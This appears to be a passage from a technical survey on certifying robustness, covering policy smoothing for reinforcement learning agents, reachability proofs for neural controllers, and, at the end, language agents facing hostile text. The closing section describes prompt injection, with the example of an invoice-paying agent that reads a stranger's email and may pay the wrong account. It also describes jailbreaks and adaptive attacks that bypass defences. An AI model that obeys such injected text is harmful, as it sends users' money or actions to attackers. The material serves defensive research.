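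## Can the reward of a whole episode be certified?

The reward of a whole episode can be certified for a smoothed policy, even against an attacker who adapts. The agent plays many episodes with random noise added to its observations, and a theorem turns its scores into a lower bound on its average score under attack. The bound holds even if the attack changes many of the agent's actions. But if the attacker can disturb every observation a little, the guarantee weakens as episodes get longer.

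### Following every episode an attack could cause

The obvious approach is to certify each action separately. In a game without chance, the score can't change if the attacker's limit per step is below the smallest certified radius in the episode. The step with the smallest radius therefore limits the guarantee for the whole episode, and in Pong the action at that step often hardly matters.

If even one step has no certificate, certifying the episode's reward requires simulating what follows from each action the agent might take at that step. Zhang and colleagues' BankHeist agent had certificates for 98.4% of its steps. At that rate, a 500-step episode has eight uncertified steps, and if two actions are possible at each, there are 256 episodes to check. At their RoadRunner agent's rate of 47.5%, there are about 10⁷⁹.

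Wu and colleagues carry out this kind of search as part of CROP. They first extend the certified radius. Comparing the best action with the third-best, instead of the runner-up, gives the perturbation size below which the agent must take one of its best two actions, and the same calculation works further down the list. The search has four steps:

1. Play the episode without an attack and record the score.
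2. Find the smallest perturbation size at which some action along the way could change.
3. Return to that state, take the alternative action and play on. Wherever the same perturbation size allows other alternatives, follow those too.
4. Take the lowest score found so far as the certified score, then go back to step 2 for the next perturbation size.

Suppose the agent scores 3 without an attack and the smallest radius in the episode is 0.02. The certified score is 3 for perturbations below 0.02. At 0.02 one action can change, which creates a second branch where the agent scores only 1. If no other action can change until the perturbations reach 0.05, the certified score stays at 1 until then.

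This bounds the score itself, not an average, and it covers adaptive attackers because the tree contains every episode they could cause. But the search needs a deterministic environment that can return to earlier states, and each tree covers only one starting state. The number of branches can also grow exponentially. Wu and colleagues searched 200 steps of Pong and Freeway, but only 10 steps of cartpole and a highway-driving simulation. In Pong, they got useful bounds only for small perturbations and little noise.

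Each certificate in the tree also has a chance α of being wrong, which they set to 5%. They put the confidence in the final score at (1 − α)ᴺ, where N is the number of states that the attacker can disturb, and expect N to be small in practice. But their threat model allows a perturbation at every step, and with N = 200 the formula gives a confidence below 0.01%. A stricter α would weaken the certificates only slightly, since splitting a total risk of 5% among a million states widens the margin on each action's rescaled value from about 0.012 to 0.029.

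### A bound on percentiles

Wu and colleagues also offer a cheaper method that needs no tree. The agent adds one random noise sample to each observation, plays 10,000 episodes, and sorts the scores. If the attacker can change each of H observations by up to ε, the changes have a total L2 size of at most ε√H. The pth percentile of the scores under attack is then at least the p′th percentile of the scores without one, where

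p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

When ε√H equals σ, the median score under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the unattacked scores. When it equals 3σ, the guarantee drops to the 0.13th percentile, about the 13th-lowest of 10,000 scores. Beyond about 3.4σ, even the lowest of the 10,000 scores is too high to serve as a bound, so in a 500-step episode ε can be at most about 0.15σ.

A theorem that Kumar and colleagues proved for policy smoothing implies that this bound covers adaptive attackers. Wu and colleagues say that the bound doesn't cover them, because its proof treats the attacker's perturbations as fixed in advance.

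### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the classifier proof

In policy smoothing, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation and acts on the result. It needs no extra runs of its network because it doesn't take a vote over many noisy copies of the observation. The attacker has a single L2 budget, B, for the whole episode.

If attackers had to choose all their perturbations in advance, the smoothing theorem for classifiers would be enough. We could join all the observations of an episode into one list of numbers. Smoothing would add Gaussian noise to this list, and the attack would shift the center of the noisy distribution by at most B. Whether the agent scored at least 10 would then play the same role as whether the network answered A.

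An adaptive attacker can change the cloud's shape as well as move it. Suppose a game has two steps, the agent observes one number per step, and B = 1. The attacker adds 0.6 to the first number, which leaves √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 for the second. The agent's first action then reveals something about the noise it drew. If the action suggests that the noise was high, the attacker adds 0.8 to the second number, and otherwise subtracts 0.8. Part of the cloud moves one way and the rest moves the other, so the result is no longer a shifted copy of the original and the half-space argument fails.

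### The adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma

Kumar and colleagues proved that this extra freedom doesn't worsen the worst case. Their three-stage proof turns any attacker into a simple one.

They first rule out random choices by the attacker, because an attacker who tosses a coin between two perturbations does no more harm than one who always picks the more harmful one. They then enlarge the last perturbation until it uses up the budget, which can only lower the guaranteed probability.

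The third stage merges perturbations, starting from the end of the episode. In the two-step game, just before the agent draws its first noise, the attacker has already chosen a first perturbation of length 0.6 and knows that 0.8 will remain for the second. Only the direction of the second perturbation is undecided. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the worst case depends only on the combined length of the two perturbations, which is 1 whatever direction the attacker picks. Spending the whole budget on the first observation gives the same worst case. In a longer episode, repeating this step moves the entire budget back to the first observation. At that point the agent hasn't done anything the attacker could adapt to, so the classifier calculation applies.

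The likelihood ratio shows why this works. Let δₜ be the attacker's perturbation at step t and nₜ the total change to the observation, including noise. An attack that uses the whole budget makes a given episode more likely by a factor of

exp((S − B²/2)/σ²), where S = δ₁·n₁ + δ₂·n₂ + … + δ_T·n_T.

This is the classifier's formula with S in place of ud and B in place of d. When there is only noise, each new term of S is Gaussian with variance σ²‖δₜ‖², given everything that happened before. These variances always add up to σ²B², so S has the same distribution however the attacker divides the budget.

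The theorem follows directly. If the agent reaches a given score with probability p when nobody attacks, it reaches that score under any attack within the budget with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the probability of a bad event, with a plus sign in place of the minus. If a smoothed driving policy crashes in 0.1% of episodes without an attack and B = σ, an attacker can raise the crash rate to at most 1.8%.

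The environment may involve chance or hidden information, and the agent may take continuous actions and remember earlier observations. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can alter each video frame once, when it arrives, and the agent keeps the altered, noisy frame in memory.

Across all possible games, the worst attack uses the whole perturbation allowance on the first observation. This attack is usually weak in a particular game, and altering only the first frame of Pong would achieve little. But Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game that meets the bound exactly. The agent is rewarded only if the first number in its noisy observation stays below a cut-off, and the attacker pushes that number up. A better guarantee would therefore require some knowledge of the game.

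### From sampled scores to an average

The theorem bounds the probability of reaching one score, and applying it to every possible score gives a lower bound on the expected return. Suppose a game awards 0, 10 or 20 points, and an unattacked agent gets at least 10 points with probability 0.95 and 20 points with probability 0.80. Its average score is 10 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.80 = 17.5. With B = σ, the two probabilities can fall to 0.74 and 0.44, so the average under attack is at least 11.8.

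The true probabilities are unknown, so Kumar and colleagues estimate them by playing 10,000 episodes. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives one margin of error that holds for all scores at once. At 95% confidence, this margin is √(ln(2/0.05)/20,000), or about 0.014. Subtracting it from 0.95 and 0.80 before applying the theorem lowers the bound in the example from 11.8 to 11.2.

For cartpole, where the agent earns a point for each step that the pole stays up, they instead estimated the chance of surviving to each of the 200 steps separately, dividing the permitted 5% risk of error among the steps. This method gave slightly better bounds.

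### Results on four tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested agents on cartpole, Freeway, Mountain Car, and a version of Pong that ends after one point. They added noise during both training and testing. A round of Pong takes about 100 steps, they stopped Freeway after 250, and the car in Mountain Car has 999 steps to reach its destination.

They also attacked agents without smoothing, using an attack that saves its budget for moments when a wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's reward, according to the agent's own value estimates. On Pong and cartpole, the undefended agents' average scores under this attack were lower than the scores guaranteed for the smoothed agents under *any* attack of the same size. Smoothing therefore provably improved robustness on those two tasks.

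The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. The certificates may be loose, but the attack may also have been weak. The attacker can estimate how an agent behaves on average over the noise, while the agent acts on a single noise sample that the attacker can't predict.

Kumar and colleagues made the Atari games randomly repeat some of the agent's actions. Without this randomness, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, which would make it perfectly robust to false observations. CROP's tree search works only in deterministic games, where such memorisation is possible.

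### Why long episodes are hard to certify

The theorem doesn't depend on the length of the episode, so if the attacker has a fixed total budget, the guaranteed probability is the same for a long episode as for a short one. In many applications, though, it makes more sense to limit each perturbation separately, because a faulty camera, for example, can distort every frame. With a limit of ε per step, the total budget after T steps is ε√T.

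The table shows the effect for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time without an attack, with σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.02.

| Steps | Total budget B | B/σ | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 3.2 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 10 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

A better agent would help only up to a point. If it succeeded in all 10,000 test episodes, we could be 95% confident that its true success rate was at least 99.97%, but the guaranteed chance of success would still fall below one half after about 1,200 steps. More noise would also help, but σ would have to grow in proportion to √T. To keep the guarantee at 0.74 for 10,000 steps, σ would have to be 2, and the agent would still have to succeed 95% of the time with that much noise. If its observations are images with pixel values from 0 to 1, it could probably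 do that only in a game that requires very little information from the screen.

Kumar and colleagues had this problem when they tried to certify a full game of Pong, which ends when one player reaches 21 points. Their certificates were too weak to be useful. They explain that the bound allows for a game in which one perturbation affects all later rewards, while in Pong each round has little influence on the next. To disrupt every round, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the agent can't tolerate correspondingly more noise.

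A simplified case shows how loose the general bound can be. Suppose an agent plays 21 separate rounds, wins each with probability 0.95, and faces an attacker with B = σ. If the attacker splits the budget evenly, each round gets 0.22σ, which can lower the chance of winning it to 0.92. Using the whole budget on one round lowers the average chance of winning only to 0.94. The general bound has to allow for 0.74 in every round, because it doesn't use the fact that the rounds are separate. Real rounds of Pong aren't fully separate, since the ball's momentum and the paddles' positions carry over. A tighter certificate would require proving a limit on how much these matter.

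### Other kinds of perturbation

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average return directly instead of going through each possible score. It uses an f-divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If p is the distribution of unattacked episodes and q is the distribution under attack, the f-divergence is the average of f(q/p) over unattacked episodes, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. An attack within the budget can produce only distributions whose divergence from p is below some limit D, so the lowest average return among all distributions within that limit is a valid lower bound on the average return under attack.

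There are infinitely many such distributions, but the problem has an equivalent form with only two unknowns, η and ν > 0. The bound is the largest value of

ν(η − E[f*(η + D − J/ν)]),

where J is the return of an unattacked episode, E is the average over such episodes, and f*(x) is the largest value of xy − f(y) over positive y. Mu and colleagues choose η and ν using 1,000 episodes and then compute the bound from 10,000 more. Any choice of η and ν gives a valid bound, so a poor one makes the certificate looser but not false.

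Mu and colleagues report higher certified returns against L2 attacks than policy smoothing gives, especially on Freeway with large attack budgets. The advantage shrinks as the noise increases. In cartpole, their method took 0.016 seconds to compute the bound for each budget, while policy smoothing took 0.039 seconds.

The improvement probably comes from handling a limited sample better. With unlimited episodes, no sound method that uses only the unattacked returns could beat Kumar and colleagues' bound on the average return. This is because, in a one-step game where the return falls steadily as the first number in the observation rises, an attacker who raises that number by B lowers the probability of reaching any given score by exactly the amount their theorem allows.

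ReCePS also covers L1 attacks, whose budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. However, an L2 certificate already covers every L1 attack with the same budget, because the L1 size of a change is never smaller than its L2 size. For L1 attacks, ReCePS uses the total variation distance, which is the most that the probability of any event can change. For Gaussian noise this distance is 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1, or 0.38 when B = σ. With p = 0.95, ReCePS therefore guarantees only 0.57, while the L2 certificate from policy smoothing guarantees 0.74.

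The more original extension concerns attackers who replace a limited number of the agent's actions in an episode. As a defense, the agent takes a wrong action with some probability, in both training and use, so a few replaced actions look much like its own random mistakes. Suppose there are two actions and the agent takes the wrong one 10% of the time. Every action then has a probability of at least 0.1, so an attacker who dictates one action can make any outcome at most ten times as likely. A 1% risk of failure becomes at most 10%. If the attacker dictates two actions, the factor is 100, and the bound on that risk rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Mu and colleagues used a more refined measure, the Rényi divergence, and found that more frequent random actions made their cartpole agent more robust.

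### Training for better certificates

Policy smoothing works with any agent, but the guarantee depends on how well the agent performs under noise. In the 400-step example, raising the success rate without an attack from 95% to 99% would raise the guaranteed rate from 36% to 63%. Agents for policy smoothing usually train on noisy observations. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) added a training objective designed to improve the certificate directly.

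Their starting point is that an action's certified radius grows with the gap between its estimated value and the runner-up's. CAMP therefore adds a penalty of

λ × max(0, m − gap)

whenever this gap is smaller than a target m, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gap is measured on noisy observations. Adding this penalty to ordinary Q-learning made the training unstable, because the network began to overestimate the value of its actions.

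Wang and colleagues solved this by training two networks together. A reference network learns the value of each action in the usual way, from noisy observations and rewards. The main network, the only one used after training, learns to prefer the same actions while widening the gap between its own two highest action values.

With CAMP, the certificate still comes from policy smoothing applied after training, so it doesn't depend on the approximations Wang and colleagues use to justify the penalty. CAMP achieved up to twice the certified expected return of earlier training methods. It requires discrete actions, and it leaves the ratio B/σ in the theorem unchanged, so certificates still weaken as episodes get longer.

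### Certifying more than the average

A good average can hide rare disasters, like those of the car that crashes in 1% of approaches. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a quantity that penalises such risks. It is the exponential utility,

(1/β) ln E[exp(β × return)], with β below 0.

For small β, this utility is roughly the average return plus β/2 times its variance, so a negative β lowers the utility of an agent with unpredictable returns. With β = −0.1, the car that sometimes crashes has a utility of about −54, while the careful braking car still has a utility of at least −7.

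Li and colleagues compute their bounds by the same optimisation as ReCePS, but use the exponential of the return instead of the return itself. They assume that the attacker disturbs only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' lemma makes this assumption unnecessary for an L2 budget, because it shows that an adaptive attacker can't move the distribution of episodes further from the unattacked one, by the measure used here, than an attacker who uses the whole budget on the first observation.

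They tested the bounds on cartpole, a simulated lunar landing, and a machine that wears out and needs repairs, varying how strongly the agents avoided risk during training. Risk-averse training generally gave higher certified bounds than ordinary training, even for the ordinary average return. In the lunar landing, the bounds rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

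Li and colleagues saw the clearest benefit at large attack budgets, but those results are the hardest to interpret. In the lunar landing task, the noise level σ was 0.05 and the budgets went up to 1, 20 times as large. At that ratio, an attack could make even the rarest bad outcomes typical, so a sound certificate can guarantee little more than the lowest possible return.

The repair problem suggests why risk-averse training helps. The machine's wear runs from 0 to 10, and a repair costs 2, or 5 if the wear has reached 9. The best policy is to repair the machine once its wear passes a threshold. Risk-averse training lowers that threshold, so a false reading is less likely to delay a repair until the machine is badly worn. But if the threshold is too low, the agent pays for repairs the machine doesn't need.

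## Can a controller be proved safe in the loop with its environment?

A controller can be proved safe in the loop if we have equations for how its actions change the world. Policy smoothing uses no such equations, so its guarantee has to cover games in which one false observation ruins every later step. With the equations, a verifier can work out which states the system might be in after each step, called the reachable set, and check that none of them is unsafe.

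### Enclosing every possible state

Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so verifiers compute an enclosure, a larger set with a simple shape such as a box. They proceed in four steps:

1. Enclose the starting states.
2. Bound the actions that the network could take anywhere in the enclosure, with the bound propagation methods used for classifiers.
3. Apply the equations of motion to the enclosed states and actions, and enclose the results.
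4. Check the new enclosure for unsafe states, then return to step 2.

If observations may be wrong, step 2 has to cover every permitted false observation. The enclosures then contain the result of every sequence of these errors, so the proof also covers an adaptive attacker.

A guarantee can hold over time despite errors at every step, because a good controller corrects them. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) analyses an aircraft taxiing along a runway, with a learned model in place of its camera. The aircraft could start up to 10 m from the centre line and up to 10° off course. The enclosures of its possible states shrank towards the centre and stopped changing after at most 26 seconds. From then on, every enclosed state led only to other enclosed states, so the guarantee has no time limit.

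Much of the early work concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice on when to turn filled a table of over two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the Reluplex verifier and used it to prove statements about single pieces of advice, such as what a network recommends when another aircraft is close ahead. Such statements don't establish that the two aircraft stay apart. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer addressed that problem by bounding the advice of networks modelled on the ACAS X family and following every way an encounter could unfold. They proved these systems safe under limits on how the aircraft move, but looser limits allowed potentially unsafe encounters.

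### Why enclosures grow, and how to tighten them

Each step starts from the previous enclosure, so any excess carries over. Suppose a cart is at position x and its controller moves it by −x/2 at every step, which halves its distance from 0. If x starts between −1 and 1, the action is between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges gives a next position between −1.5 and 1.5, although the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. Like interval bound propagation, the calculation adds extremes that never occur together, such as a position of 1 and a move of +0.5, which only a cart at −1 would make. After ten steps, the cart is within 0.001 of its target, but the enclosure runs from about −58 to 58.

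The shape of the enclosure matters too. If the motion turns a square set by 45°, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. If each step turns the previous box and encloses it in a new upright one, eight steps return the true set to its original position but produce an enclosure with 256 times the original area.

One remedy is to treat the controller and the equations of motion as a single function. For the cart, x − x/2 simplifies to x/2, and the bound is exact. Multi-step analysis, also called symbolic analysis, does this over several steps, expressing a later position in terms of the starting position instead of putting a new box around it at each step. The calculation then contains a copy of the network for every step, so it soon becomes very large.

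Splitting the starting set also helps. With the cart's range cut into 20 equal pieces, even the crude method gives ±0.55 after one step instead of ±1.5. But in a system with 12 state variables, cutting each variable's range in two already produces 4,096 pieces.

A verifier can also work backwards from the unsafe states to find which earlier states could lead to them. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) give each state a value, which is the closest the system would come to danger if all errors were as harmful as possible. They compute these values on a grid, from the end of the episode back to the beginning. A state is safe if its value is above zero.

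The backward method estimated a smaller dangerous region than NNV, a tool that propagates sets, for a simulated rover whose position estimate could be off by half a metre in each direction. NNV's region was 1.9 times as large when the rover drove for half a second, and 3.2 times as large at 2.5 seconds. In another rover test, 10,000 random simulations from each grid point missed many unsafe states that the backward method found. The grid limits the method to small systems, because with 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and twelve need 10²⁴.

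*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduced CLIPPER, a verifier that combines splitting with multi-step analysis. It bounds nonlinear equations of motion above and below with linear functions, so that bound propagation can handle the physics and the network together. It can also split the states at later steps as well as at the start. With the same number of pieces, this made the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in two tests.

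CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for neural network controllers. In four of them, the property to be proved is false, so the tools could only compute reachable sets. CLIPPER did this for all four and proved six of the other eight, solving ten in total. The next best tool, CORA, solved eight. CORA was faster on problems with turning vehicles, probably because CLIPPER reports its results as boxes aligned with the coordinate axes.

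No tool solved the quadrotor problem, which has 12 state variables, or the spacecraft docking problem, which has only four. But CLIPPER computed the reachable sets of an aircraft with 12 variables in 15 seconds, so the number of variables alone doesn't determine the difficulty.

### Cameras need a model of what they would see

The controllers in that competition receive the state directly as a short list of numbers. If a controller uses a camera instead, the verifier also needs a description of the images possible in each state. Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a car 5 m ahead, because those images depend on the weather, the light, the car's appearance and everything else on the road.

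Lin and colleagues' proof for the taxiing aircraft uses bounds on the network's errors instead of the pictures themselves. They measured how far the network's estimates of position and heading were from the truth on simulated runway images, and assumed that future errors would stay within similar bounds. They could prove the aircraft safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered 99.68% of the observed errors, but not with slightly wider ones. If each picture had a 0.32% chance of an error outside the bounds, 20 independent pictures would have a 6% chance of at least one such error. After such an error, the aircraft might still be safe, but the proof would no longer apply.

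*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) uses geometry to predict camera images in simple scenes. It divides a scene into its moving parts, such as the two arms of a double pendulum, bounds how each pixel changes as the parts rotate and shift, and then combines the parts into one image. The method handled colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels, and its bounds cover every image its camera model can produce. But the enclosures became looser over time, and generally with larger images. The method also needs a scene that, unlike a street, divides neatly into known parts.

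For such scenes, researchers train a surrogate, a network that generates a picture from a state. A verifier can then bound the behavior of the surrogate, the controller and the equations of motion as one system. Sydney Katz and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its pictures from real ones. The generator takes the state and a few extra numbers, called latents, which account for differences between pictures of the same state. The verifier has to cover every combination of latent values in a chosen range.

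Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that a GAN's latents have no physical meaning and make the set of possible pictures unrealistically large. Their camera surrogate has no latents and produces a single picture for each state. Across four control tasks, this narrowed the bounds on how well the controller met its safety or performance goal by a factor of 1.9 to 69. The surrogate and the network that processes its pictures caused about 67% to 78% of the remaining looseness in the bounds, and the equations of motion caused the rest. Because the surrogate produces only one picture per state, the proof can't cover changes in lighting.

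### The emergency-braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues used a surrogate to test an emergency-braking controller in a simulated car approaching a stopped vehicle. The state consists of the distance d, up to 60 m, and the speed v, up to 30 m/s. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel picture, and a second turns this estimate and the true speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1. The state then changes to

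d′ = d − 0.05v and v′ = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u).

The car has to stop before d reaches 0. It slows down even without braking, so every run ends within 238 steps. From about 32% of the starting states, no controller can stop the car in time, since even full braking from 30 m/s takes more than 57 m.

Cai and colleagues divided the states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, and replaced the camera with a GAN that produces grayscale pictures. In simulation, they found crashes starting from 3,463 of the cells. For the rest, they computed the reachable set and rounded it outwards to whole cells before continuing the computation.

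With rounding after every step, they couldn't prove any cell safe, even the one with the greatest distance and the lowest speed. A car in that cell moves at most 1.5 cm per step, but the rounded set extends a whole cell closer to the obstacle. Without braking, the car loses only 0.13 m/s per step, less than half the range of speeds a cell covers, so rounding can also restore the speed the car has just lost. After enough steps, the rounded set reaches the obstacle. They proved 384 cells safe by rounding after every second step, and 2,669 by rounding after every third. Combining more than three steps made the network too large to analyse in practice, which left 3,868 cells unresolved.

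Slowing the controller from 20 decisions per second to 5 made the state change more between roundings, and the share of unresolved cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%. The slower controller was slightly worse at braking, and simulations found 4.4% more unsafe cells.

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues resolved every cell of the original 20 Hz problem in their paper on stochastic world models. They used simulation to search each cell for crashes, then tried proofs that needed more and more computation. Following the car forwards proved 2,208 cells safe. Tighter bounds and splitting proved another 551. Multi-step analysis added only three, and they have not yet determined why. For the remaining 3,774, they followed the car forwards for part of the run, then worked backwards from a collision to show that none of the states reached so far could lead to one.

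| Camera surrogate | Work | Proved safe | Unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

An "unsafe" cell contains at least one starting state that can lead to a crash, but other states in the same cell may be safe. 34.6% of cells are unsafe, so the controller brakes nearly as well as physics allows, at least with images from this surrogate.

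Almost all of the 1,043 GPU-hours went to the cells that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved, averaging about 16 minutes per cell. The 2,669 cells they had already proved took less than 10 hours in total. This is a lot of computation for a system with two state variables and 1,024-pixel images.

The benchmark also has a colour version, for which Cai and colleagues had results only with a slower controller. Its GAN was too large for Akinwande and colleagues to verify in the memory of an H100 graphics processor, so they replaced it with a world model, a network trained to predict what the camera would show, which has 29,000 parameters instead of 3.9 million. They also replaced the attention-based network that estimates the distance with a convolutional one that takes less computation to verify, so the colour result is for a different controller from the one in the released benchmark. They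 had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells, and estimate that the whole problem would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

### What the proof says about a real camera

The proofs cover every picture the surrogate can produce, but no theorem connects those pictures to the ones a camera would take. As Cai and colleagues acknowledge, a controller that is safe with the GAN may still be unsafe in the real world.

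The grayscale result is complete, but its surrogate, a GAN, is poor. Akinwande and colleagues compared the GAN's images with frames from a driving simulator, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The GAN scored 0.45, matching the scene's average brightness but losing most of its structure. Its training images were never published, so part of the mismatch could come from differences between them and the simulator frames. The colour world model scored 0.82, but the proof using it is unfinished.

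The usual reply is that researchers can measure and improve surrogates. The world model's only latent is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°, so the conditions the proof is meant to cover are clear. The sun may jump to a different height at every step. Geng and colleagues train their surrogate to produce pictures that lead the controller to the same actions as the originals, since errors in the background don't matter if the controller ignores them. On their own braking task, the average error in the braking command was 0.025, compared with 0.12 for a GAN.

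These measurements make a proof more informative, but they don't extend it to the real camera. That would require a number η such that, in every state, the action taken on the real picture is within η of one taken on some surrogate picture. The verifier could then widen the range of actions by η at each step. But η has to cover every possible picture, and a test set contains only a sample of them. Smaller average errors also don't guarantee similar behaviour. In Geng and colleagues' braking task, the GAN's error in the braking command was almost five times that of their surrogate, yet the car's path deviated from the original by 5.3% of the state range with the GAN and 4.5% with the surrogate.

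The "real" pictures in both works also come from simulators, so there is a second gap between the simulator and the road. The proof may not cover rain, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar vehicle. It may also not cover an attacker's printed patch, because the perturbation set contains only changes the latents can produce.

Crashes found with a surrogate are easier to trust than proofs of safety. Engineers can rerun the same scenario in a better simulator or on a test track and see whether the car crashes there too. Test drives can't confirm a proof of safety in the same way.

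### Learning with the proof in view

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) replaces physics that is too complex for verifiers, such as the hopper's, with a neural network that learns to predict the next state. Its system, CAROL, passes bounds through the policy and this learned model in turn to compute a lower limit on the return under attack. It then trains the policy to raise both this limit and the ordinary return.

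They illustrate the calculation with an agent that starts in state 1 and takes an action equal to its observation, which may be wrong by up to 0.5. The reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is that sum plus random noise that averages zero. The first action is between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward and the average next state are both between 1.5 and 2.5. The second observation is then between 1 and 3, and the second reward between 2.5 and 5.5. The expected return over the two steps is therefore at least 4, compared with 6 without an attack.

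The learned model can be wrong, so the guarantee is statistical. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true return R under the worst attack satisfies

R ≥ R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δₘ)ᵀ)C.

R̂ is the average of the lower limits computed in N sampled runs of T steps, and Var is the variance of those limits. δₘ is the probability that the model's prediction is off by more than the error already allowed for in R̂, and C is a constant. Yang and colleagues use δₘ = 0.1, which makes the last term 65% of C after 10 steps and 88% after 20. The certified returns they report are values of R̂, without the two deductions.

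In tests on four simulated robots, including the hopper, CAROL's certified returns were consistently higher than those of other robust training methods. But the certificates cover only short runs and perturbations of 1/255. The bounds were no longer good after 10 steps for Ant, a four-legged robot, and after 20 for HalfCheetah, while a normal episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. CAROL's agents did well against an actual attack with perturbations more than ten times as large. The Ant agent's score fell only from 5,697 to 5,362, while the score of an agent trained by the same basic method without CAROL fell from 4,052 to 406.

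A barrier function can prove a system safe without following it step by step. It assigns each state a number, h, that is below zero in every unsafe state. If h starts at zero or above, and no step can take it from there to below zero, the system stays safe forever. The proof covers a single step from each state, so error does not accumulate over time.

The car that brakes when its sensor shows 15 m or less has a simple barrier function, h = d − v²/10, which is how far from the obstacle it would stop if it braked now. Braking keeps h constant, and driving on for one more reading lowers it by at most 1 m. The car always brakes within 13 m of the obstacle, and every state where h is below 1 m is within that range, so h never falls below zero.

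A Lyapunov function proves that a system reaches its target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For the cart that halves its distance from 0, x² is a Lyapunov function.

Few systems have functions this easy to find, so researchers train a neural network to act as the barrier or Lyapunov function. A verifier then has to prove that the conditions hold at every state in a region. The controller's observations remain a problem because the state estimated from them can be wrong. Lin and colleagues describe barrier functions from 2021 that allow for a fixed error in this estimate, but such a function may not exist if the error is too large. For example, if a car has to swerve and its sensors don't show which side the obstacle is on, neither direction is sure to be safe. Versions from 2025 adapt while the system is running and don't need an error bound fixed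 in advance. Lin and colleagues, who propose their backward method as an alternative, say that it is still hard to construct barrier functions and to ensure that a safe action exists everywhere.

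## Can a language agent be certified against hostile text?

Parts of a language agent can be certified against hostile text, but only for narrowly defined attacks. Each proof in this section assumes a limit on how many tokens (words or word fragments) an attacker adds to a prompt, how many retrieved documents they control, or how many training examples they corrupt. None of the proofs covers a whole agent that reads whatever strangers write and acts on it.

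### How an agent comes to follow a stranger's instructions

A tool-using agent works in a loop, which Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, describe in five steps:

1. A person gives the agent a goal.
2. A language model breaks the goal into smaller tasks.
3. The model chooses a tool, such as a web search or a payment service, and the surrounding software runs it.
4. The software adds the result to the model's context, the text it works from, and the model updates its plan.
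5. The loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal or a stopping condition. People check its work far less often than it acts.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoices. The agent searches the mailbox and opens an email from a stranger saying that all open invoices should now be paid into a different account. That text enters the same context as the user's request. Language models don't reliably separate instructions they should follow from text they should only read, so the agent may pay the stranger. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Syed and colleagues cite an early benchmark of 1,054 cases in which attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded about a quarter of the time.

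In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user writes the hostile text, usually to get a harmful answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. Much of the early work on certificates for language models concerned jailbreaks.

Defences without proofs have fared badly against attackers who adapt to them. In a 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, stronger adaptive attacks bypassed defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection, as cited in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

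### Why text has no natural norm ball

For images, a small norm ball contains mostly pictures that look the same to a person. No simple distance groups texts by meaning in this way. Deleting "not" from "Do not forward the invoice" reverses its meaning, while "Keep that bill to yourself" means much the same as the original but shares almost no words with it. A limit on the number of changed words would therefore allow the reversed instruction but not the paraphrase.

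Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that changing 2.3 g of a chemical to 2.2 g alters only one character but could matter in an experiment. They also give the example of advice on cleaning a surface, which is equally safe whether it begins with "You" or "To" but becomes dangerous if "bleach and water" is replaced with "bleach and ammonia".

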